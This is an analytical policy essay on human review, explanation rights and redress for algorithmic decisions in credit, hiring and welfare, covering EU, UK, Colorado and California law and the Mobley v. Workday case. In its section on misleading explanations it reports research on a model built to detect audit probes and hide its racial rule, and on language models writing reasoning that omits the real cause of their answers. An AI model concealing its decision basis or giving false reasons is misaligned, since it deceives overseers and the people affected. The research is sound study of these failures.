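*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology-policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee public-sector software. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker who failed to stop it.

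Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its staff could oversee this particular tool. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The AI Act requires less. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that this awareness improves the overseers' decisions.

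The critique is persuasive about reviewers who check the software's result before it takes effect, but less persuasive about people who reconsider a case after someone objects, because they usually learn something new. The loan officer who sees "one missed payment" cannot know the record is wrong until the applicant produces the receipt. But only people who object get this kind of review, as Robodebt's victims found. Protection therefore needs review both before the decision takes effect and after an objection, and an organisation should not use a weak check beforehand to justify making appeals difficult.

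### How many errors a weak review leaves

Suppose software flags 10,000 people for investigation and 36% of the flags are wrong. This was roughly the share for Amsterdam's original welfare model, if the Dutch and non-Dutch groups are the same size. A reviewer who catches one in five of these 3,600 errors removes 720 people from the list and leaves 2,880 who should not be on it.

The organisation could truthfully report that a person examined every case and overturned hundreds. Yet 31% of the remaining 9,280 flags would still be wrong.

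An organisation can misjudge how good its reviewers are if it looks only at the overturn rate, the share of the software's results that they change.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags removed | Correct flags removed | Overturn rate | People still wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches one error in five and removes no correct flags | 720 | 0 | 7.2% | 2,880 |
| Overturns 10% of flags at random | 360 | 640 | 10% | 3,240 |
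| Catches four errors in five and removes 5% of correct flags | 2,880 | 320 | 32% | 720 |

The person who overturns flags at random has a higher overturn rate than the one who catches a fifth of the errors, but leaves more people wrongly flagged. A very low rate is still a warning if other evidence shows that the software is often wrong. With 36% of 10,000 flags wrong, an overturn rate of 1% would mean that reviewers had missed at least 3,500 of the 3,600 errors.

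Officials who can overrule software sometimes almost never do. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon. Their reasons included lack of time and fear of their supervisors.

### What a real review needs

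Reviewers need the authority to change the result and must be able to use it without penalty. Australia's home-care assessors could not change the funding tool's result even when they could see it was wrong. Formal authority may not be enough. If a caseworker has to write a page to overturn a flag but only press a button to accept it, or if a manager questions every disagreement, most flags will stand. An employer can reduce this pressure by asking for equally brief reasons for accepting a flag and for overturning it.

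They also need time. Reading 10,000 files at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees for a year. At two minutes a file, one employee could finish in nine weeks, and the savings from automation would look much larger. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the refusals would have taken about 100 hours in total, and the doctors could not have read the patients' files. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

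Reviewers must have information besides the score. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims did not know why the model had selected those claims, while hotline staff in Allegheny County knew what the caller had said. Requiring reviewers to reach a view before they see the software's may also help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants liked these measures less, so a busy office may be tempted to drop them.

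Finally, the organisation has to measure whether the review works. It can have other staff judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's verdict. It can also add old cases with known errors to the reviewers' caseload and count how many they catch, much as airports test security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The British regulator's draft test covers authority, training and records, but not the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors. Without that measurement, a company may sincerely but wrongly believe that its reviewers protect people.

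The EU's data protection authorities have chosen recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action, a yearly exercise in which national authorities examine the same subject at the same time and pool their findings. If they only ask employers whether a person takes part in hiring decisions, most will probably say yes, as the British employers did. The authorities could also ask how long reviewers spend on each rejected application and how often they change the result, then check the answers against the employers' logs.

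## What must people be told so that they can challenge a decision?

The loan applicant has a receipt for the payment she supposedly missed, but a bare refusal gives her no reason to look for it.

Someone refused a loan by a bank may need to know four things. The first is whether software took part in the decision, since some rights apply only if it did. The second is what data about her it used, so that she can find factual mistakes. The third is why it reached that result, so that she can argue that the bank relied on something irrelevant or unlawful. The fourth is what would have changed the result, so that she can decide whether to dispute the refusal or pay off some debt and apply again.

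### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the applicant earns £3,200 a month and pays £1,280 of it, or 40%, towards her debts. The model estimates her default risk at 27%, above the bank's cut-off of 20%. The bank could send her any of these three explanations, all of which accurately describe what the model did.

| Type of explanation | What the bank might write | What she could contest |
|---|---|---|
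| General description | "We use software that estimates the risk of default from payment history and existing debts." | Whether the bank may use such software or such data at all |
| List of factors | "The main reasons were a missed payment in March and the share of your income that goes on debt." | The missed payment, and the 40% if the bank has her income or debts wrong |
| Counterfactual | "With an income £3,000 a month higher, you would have been accepted." | Her recorded income, if it is wrong |

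A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to give people useful reasons without disclosing the model. The counterfactual in the table is correct, since £1,280 is 20.6% of £6,200, which brings her risk just below 20%. But it is not much use to her, because she would have to nearly double her income.

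Other counterfactuals are equally correct. The model would have accepted her if her debt payments had been £620 a month lower, or if her file had shown no missed payment. Only the one about the missed payment would lead her to the bank's mistake, and the bank chooses which one to send. A better rule would require the bank to list every fact that would have changed the result on its own. That is easy with two facts but unwieldy with hundreds, so the bank might have to prioritise facts that the applicant can check.

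Following a counterfactual may not work either. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one fact often changes others. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job may lose points for having a new employer. The bank may also have changed its model by the time she applies again.

### How explanations can mislead

Even in a formula this simple, the "main reason" for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Regulation B is the American federal rule that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary lets them compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. With averages invented for illustration, the two methods give different main reasons for refusing the woman in the example.

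| Compared with | Average missed payments | Average share of income on debt | Added by her missed payment | Added by her debts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.70 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.40 | Debts |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.75 | 35% | 0.30 | 0.10 | Missed payment |

The figures use the model's own weights. For instance, her one missed payment is 0.3 more than the average for all applicants, and multiplying that by the weight of 1.2 gives 0.36. A bank that used the first method and gave only the main reason would draw her attention to her debts, and she might never learn about the missed payment.

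More complicated models leave more room for explanations to differ. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each factor mattered by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods in 2022 and found that they often differed on which factors mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such differences, and many relied on the method they preferred.

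A company could also use these tools to hide how its model makes decisions. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone, yet LIME and SHAP often attributed its predictions to harmless factors. The model could detect the altered inputs that the tools create, because they don't look much like real people, and switch to a harmless rule. This shows only that such deception is possible, but lenders choose the explanation method, and their interests conflict with those of the applicants they refuse.

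Language models can write fluent reasons that have little to do with what caused their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A caseworker who asks a language model why it recommended a refusal may therefore give the claimant a plausible but false explanation.

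Counterfactuals have the advantage that an inspector can test them. If the bank claims that £3,000 more a month would have been enough, the inspector can enter the higher income and see whether the model accepts the applicant.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely determines how much a lender in the EU must explain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

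In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The decision was final, but the agency provided nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to act. CK then went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive her data, the formula and the value she had been given for each factor. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

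The CJEU instead held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula, which most people could not understand, nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right. The complexity of the software does not excuse a failure to explain it. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent CK did not match the assessment that led to her being refused.

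Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment leaves people like CK dependent on that regulator or court, because they may not be able to verify an explanation themselves. The suggestion about counterfactuals is also risky if a company is allowed to choose an unhelpful one. However, the GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data. The loan applicant could find the missed payment there, even if the bank's explanation mentioned only her income.

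This right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include a credit agency's score. If a loan officer took a real part in the refusal, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. It requires deployers to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

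Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and does not cover simple rules that fall outside the Act's definition of AI. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it. It sets no deadline for the answer and does not specify how detailed the reasons must be.

The right in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so people probably cannot use it until 2 December 2027. The exemption for older private systems may also limit the right.

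### Public registers

A register of public-sector software can help people find out about a system before it affects them. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and Amsterdam listed Smart Check there. But the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the register. That count included experiments and internal tools, so the share missing may be smaller for systems that affect decisions about citizens.

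The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form in which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, its data and the part people play in the decision. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments, through policy rather than law. By January 2025 it had published only 33 records, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

Leslie (2024) argues in *AI and automation* that public bodies should be legally required to follow the standard. Leslie's employer, the British legal charity Public Law Project, found that people often could not learn what part automation had played in a decision. Lawyers told the charity that public bodies refused freedom of information requests with little regard for whether disclosure would do harm. Some clients won before their cases reached court, which left a possibly unlawful system running for everyone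 else. Tribunal rulings in favour of Robodebt's victims also left that system running.

Registers are more useful for challenging a method than a particular decision. If a register had included an accurate entry for Robodebt in 2016, a welfare lawyer could have seen that the program averaged annual income and compared this with the statute. But a claimant could not have learned from the entry which payslips were missing from her file.

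### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. It postponed the law, then repealed it in 2026 before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run a risk management programme and assess their systems' impact. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the legislature removed all of these duties, along with the requirement to report to the attorney general. Industry critics had called the requirements unworkable and especially hard on small companies, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The Trump administration also opposed the Act.

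Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public benefits. It covers technology that uses personal data to compute an output used to make, guide or assist a decision, so a fixed rule can count as well as a learned score. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. A calculation like Robodebt's would probably meet that definition. However, the law applies to persons "doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether this includes state agencies.

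The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology, but a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request the system's name, version, developer and data sources. The person can then ask for instructions on obtaining and correcting their data, and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

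The statute does not define that phrase, so a bank that makes thousands of small loans might argue that reviewing them costs too much. People can correct facts but not scores, so the loan applicant could have the missed payment removed but could not demand a correction of the 27%. If the bank then declined to review her case, the statute would not expressly require it to run the model again.

The law also has broad exemptions. It treats insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and exempts most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law. It largely excludes fraud detection, as EU law does.

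### The rules and the lawsuit

The 2024 Act would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new statute requires only a description of the decision and the software's role, but the attorney general's August draft rules would restore the requirement to give reasons (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). Under the draft, a company could not simply cite its internal standards. If a risk score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how the software influenced a decision would be breaking the law, so companies would have good reason not to buy software that nobody can explain.

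Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. The loan applicant still wouldn't know what had lowered her credit score, so she would have to request her data. Lenders that already send a refusal notice under federal credit law could also use that notice to meet the draft's requirements if they added the details about the software and the applicant's rights.

The attorney general released a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The law firm and industry comments focus on how much companies must disclose and how soon. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw objects to naming every data source and to disclosing scores that might help people work out a company's model, and asks for at least 12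 months to comply.

The sharpest dispute is over when software has influenced a decision. The revised draft presumes that it has if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the company can then rebut the presumption with records of an independent review, which an applicant cannot access. Experiments have repeatedly found that people follow wrong advice from software, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the company.

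Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude software that applies fixed criteria set by people, arguing that it exercises no discretion. This exclusion could mean that the law would not cover a scheme like Robodebt at all. By contrast, EPIC told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

The Colorado Attorney General's office has committed to adopting rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Individuals cannot sue under the new law.

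A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 Act in federal court, arguing that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The attorney general agreed to a pause. The resulting court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

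Under that wording, a company that ignored the law during the pause could escape punishment even after the pause ended. The repeal removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of its claims may no longer matter. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended. The new duties may therefore begin on 1 January even though no one can enforce them.

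### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Developers and deployers of any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or use of personal data |
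| Software covered | Software that materially influences a decision | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice before use | A general notice with instructions for learning more | How the software works, the person's rights and the alternative process |
| Information about a decision | An account within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request, how the software used the person's data, its output and the business's use of that output |
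| Ways to avoid or challenge the decision | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |

California gives the people it covers more than Colorado does, but its rules cover fewer decisions. If a recruiter reads both the software's score and the CV, knows how to interpret the score, and has the authority to ignore it, California's rules do not apply. Colorado's do if the score affected the result. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wants Colorado to raise its threshold because it is lower than California's. A higher threshold would give companies in Colorado an incentive to add a reviewer to escape the rules, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

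A business need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A job applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore lose the right to appeal if the employer concludes that the software does not discriminate. Many loan applicants fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

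### Can notice and appeal replace prevention?

Supporters of Colorado's change see it as an improvement on the 2024 Act. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. There is a reasonable argument for this change. Measures of fairness conflict, so a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination leaves a company unsure which disparity between groups it has to remove. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. Applicants may also never read an impact assessment, while a letter with specific reasons may lead one of them to a mistake that no test of the model would find. In the loan example, the model could be accurate and fair on average even though the woman's payment record was wrong.

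Notice and appeal help only people who use them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people a year, 50 of them ask for a review, and the reviewers reverse 40 of those refusals. If testing before launch had prevented a fifth of the wrong refusals, it would have helped 200 people, including many who would never have asked for a review.

Individual reasons are also a poor way to discover discrimination. A lender might tell every recent migrant it refuses that their credit history is too short. Each explanation could be accurate, but the recipients cannot see how many migrants the lender refused or whether they would have repaid. Only someone with records of the whole group can find that out, and Colorado's new law does not require anyone to check.

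Notice and appeal catch different mistakes from testing, so they cannot replace a duty to test. The complaint about cost better supports exempting small deployers, or placing most of the duty on the provider, than abolishing the duty. California requires businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions both to assess the risks and to inform people.

Appeals could help more people if a company that found an error in one case had to look for the same error in others. Neither state expressly requires this. Under such a rule, the loan applicant's receipt could lead the bank to check whether the same payment system had wrongly recorded other payments as missed.

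## How can a wrong decision be reversed and compensated?

Suppose the bank corrects the loan applicant's file after seeing her receipt. By then she has borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher rate, which will cost her £400 in extra interest. The correction doesn't repay the £400, and it doesn't help other customers whose payments the same system wrongly recorded as missed. Full redress would take several more steps, and people drop out at each one.

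### From a refusal to a remedy

A person first has to notice that something is wrong, and a wrongful rejection looks just like a justified one. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from an academic paper. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company turned away more than 200 qualified Americans, each of whom could have mistaken the rejection for bad luck.

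The next step is to connect the harm to the software. One iTutorGroup applicant did this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates, and got an interview only with the later birth date. Few people can run such a test, and comparing yourself with someone else is less reliable. In 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with the same finances, and that appeals failed. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

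The person must then work out who is responsible. The bank may blame the firm that built the model, and the firm may reply that the bank chose the cut-off. Sometimes the blame falls on a loan officer who had little control over the model or the cut-off. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone".

When someone challenges a decision, the other side holds most of the evidence. Teachers in Houston risked dismissal because of scores from a private company's software, but they could not check the scores because the company treated the method as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed them to take their claim to trial. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

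Choosing where to complain can also be confusing. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, find that internal complaints, regulators and courts overlap and are fragmented as routes to redress under three EU digital laws. EU law guarantees access to a court only as a last resort, so a country may require people to complain to the data protection authority first, and someone who takes these steps in the wrong order can lose months.

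A claimant must prove both that the decision was wrong and that it caused a loss. This is fairly easy for the loan applicant, because the bank would have accepted her without the missed payment. It is much harder for a job applicant. If software unlawfully removed her from a pool of 50 equally good candidates for one job, she lost a 2% chance of getting it.

Even a good remedy may come too late. In August 2020, an algorithm gave many students in England lower exam grades than their teachers had. Within days, after protests, the government gave students their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. This corrected the results for everyone without individual appeals, which is rare, but some students had already lost their university places.

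### Comparing the routes

The table shows the main routes in the UK, except for product liability, where it describes the EU's new rules.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the person | Who must prove what | Can it change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The person the decision is about | Usually nothing | The person points out a mistake or sends new evidence | Only if the organisation chooses to look further |
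| Benefits tribunal | Claimants, usually after reconsideration | No fee | The tribunal looks at the facts afresh | Rarely, since it decides one case |
| Judicial review | People or groups with a sufficient interest, against public bodies | High, and the loser usually pays both sides' lawyers | The claimant shows that the decision was unlawful, not just mistaken | Yes, a court can strike down a policy |
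| Data protection regulator | People whose data an organisation used | Nothing | The regulator investigates if it takes up the complaint | Yes, through orders and fines, but it does not award compensation |
| Ombudsman | Customers or citizens in the sectors it covers | Nothing | The ombudsman gathers evidence from both sides | Usually only by recommendation |
| Discrimination claim | People disadvantaged because of a protected characteristic | No fee in employment tribunals; fees and possibly the other side's costs in the county court | The claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove or justify it | Sometimes, through an injunction |
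| Data protection claim | People harmed by unlawful use of data | Court fees and possibly the other side's costs | The claimant proves the breach, the damage and the link; the organisation must prove it was not responsible | Sometimes, through an order to comply |
| Product liability (EU) | People with an injury, damaged property or lost data | Court and legal costs | The claimant proves the defect, the damage and the link, but not fault | No, it only pays compensation |

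The loan applicant would probably do best to complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free, and if she accepts its decision, the bank must pay any award. But the bank would not have to check anyone else's file after paying her £400.

By contrast, one successful judicial review can end an unlawful policy for everybody, but the claimant must apply within three months at most, get the court's permission and risk a large legal bill. A complaint to a regulator is free and can change a whole system, but it may leave the victims without compensation, as the Uber drivers' complaint has so far.

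### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of redress for algorithmic hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to thousands of organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He also alleges that one employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that another turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there on contract.

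Mobley sued in February 2023. He could rely on adverse impact, so he did not need to show that anyone meant to discriminate. It was less clear whether he could sue Workday, since the statutes apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts but let Mobley amend it.

In July 2024 Lin accepted that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands over a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and this theory could affect many software suppliers. Lin tested Workday's position with an invented case in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for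 the intentional discrimination.

The theory has limits. Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also relied on the allegation that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". A supplier whose program only enforces an employer's own fixed rule might therefore escape liability, leaving the employer responsible. The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, because a judge at this stage assumes that the alleged facts are true.

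In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which is like a class action except that people must opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). She then included applicants screened by HiredScore, a product from a company that Workday had bought, and in December she approved a plan for notifying people (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

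Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. In March, Lin held that federal law lets job applicants, not just employees, bring age claims based on adverse impact, HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In June she had ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That reply does not address the claim about employment gaps, because an employer could treat gaps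 as a matter of qualifications.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored the great majority of those who joined. It adds that customers switch the features on and configure them, that recruiters make the decisions, and that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

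Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But the feature could still have reduced applicants' chances. If employers reject 95% of applicants without the feature and 97% with it, almost everyone is rejected either way, yet the chance of success falls from 5% to 3%. The plaintiffs need data to show such a difference. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

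If Lin accepts that each job needs its own trial, the agency theory would still be available, but few applicants could afford to use it. The regulator, the EEOC, is unlikely to sue in their place. It supported Mobley in 2024, but an executive order of April 2025 directed it to stop relying on adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Even before that, the EEOC had not started a case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It did sue iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle, but that software apparently just compared birth dates.

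### The gaps in discrimination law

European law tries to help claimants by sharing the burden of proof. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must show that there was none. In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) finds that the burden often shifts too late to help. Some national courts demand a lot of evidence first, and a rejected applicant usually can't see how the system treated anyone else. Workers in one office may compare their pay, but people rejected by the same software do not know one another.

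The law also distinguishes between direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination through a neutral-looking rule. EU law permits direct discrimination only within narrow exceptions, but under both EU and Dutch law a defendant can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is proportionate. Suppose a lender's model marks down applicants from a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Unless a court found that the district was inseparable from ethnicity, it would probably treat this as indirect discrimination, and the lender could then defend the rule by showing that it predicts default.

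EU equality directives protect only a closed list of characteristics: sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. A person who gets a lower score from a model for being poor has no claim under them unless the practice also disadvantages a listed group. The directives also mostly fail to recognise combined disadvantage, such as that of migrant women, although a model can easily penalise someone for several characteristics at once. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, so judges can recognise other characteristics, but people can bring Convention claims only against states.

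Xenidis sees more promise in equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment in each EU country. Some can sue without an identified victim. The CJEU considered such a case in 2008, after a Belgian company director said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants. With this power, no victim has to notice the harm, but an equality body still has to learn that the software exists. Xenidis would therefore give these bodies a right to demand information about any system that helps make decisions, not only fully automated ones. The AI Act will also let people complain to the market surveillance authorities, but it does not require the authorities to investigate.

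### When the software uses somebody else's data

Some people have even fewer options because the algorithm that harms them doesn't use their personal data. *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?* (Lawrence-Archer and Naik, 2023), a legal analysis by the British firm AWO, works through three invented cases under UK law.

In the first, London's police use anonymised records of crimes and arrests to decide where to patrol, and the software keeps sending officers to areas with large ethnic minority populations. Residents could argue in a judicial review that the police had considered irrelevant factors, but the law is unsettled, and the costs and short deadline would deter many. The public sector equality duty is a more dependable protection, and would in practice require the police to assess the tool's effect on different groups.

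In the second case, a train company changes fares in real time. Passengers are better protected here, because consumer and competition law has fairly strong enforcement through regulators and group claims. A claim of indirect discrimination would probably fail, since the company could justify its pricing.

In the third, a social media platform's software removes too many lawful posts and penalises languages other than English. Lawrence-Archer and Naik conclude that the Online Safety Bill, which became law that October, would encourage this automation more than restrain it. A user could sue for discrimination in the county court but might have to pay the platform's legal costs, which could reach hundreds of thousands of pounds.

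These are lawyers' predictions about invented facts, and no court has tested them, but they suggest that the passengers' advantage comes from an organised way to enforce their rights together. British equality law creates no group rights, so an individual has to bring the claim even when the harm affects a whole neighbourhood.

One response would be to give communities collective rights over data that affect them. Tennison, whose organisation commissioned the analysis, mentions in an introduction with the same title the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's objection that a collective might put the majority's interests above the minority's. In the policing case, a neighbourhood might vote for more patrols that mainly burden its young Black men. Letting residents' groups challenge unlawful uses of data, but not consent on anyone's behalf, would avoid much of this problem.

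### Faulty software as a faulty product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

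These rules would help a patient whose diagnostic software missed a tumour, but not the loan applicant. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost personal files. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Most of the harm from hiring, credit and benefits software falls into those categories.

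Someone who became seriously depressed after a false debt notice might have a claim for psychological harm. But they would have to persuade a court that a debt-calculating program can be "defective", meaning unsafe. If a public agency had written the program for its own use, the directive would probably not apply, because it covers products supplied commercially.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over other kinds of loss under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach affected the software's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of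 agreement. National rules on fault therefore still decide whether people can recover most financial losses, and the result may differ between countries.

### Why a £400 loss needs a group

Suppose the applicant sues the bank in a small-claims court, where the loser does not pay the other side's lawyers. She has a 60% chance of winning £400 in damages. She pays a £100 fee, which she gets back if she wins, and spends 20 hours on the case, valuing her time at £12 an hour. Her expected damages are 0.6 × £400 = £240, from which she must subtract 0.4 × £100 = £40 in expected lost fees and £240 for her time. Suing would leave her £40 worse off on average, even with a good case.

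Suppose the same recording fault cost 10,000 customers £400 each, or £4 million in total. Preparing one claim for all of them costs £600,000, and if it fails, the group must pay £500,000 towards the bank's costs. With the same 60% chance of winning, the expected damages are £2.4 million and the expected costs are £600,000 + 0.4 × £500,000 = £800,000. The expected gain is £1.6 million, or £160 a person, and hardly any of the customers have to spend time on the claim.

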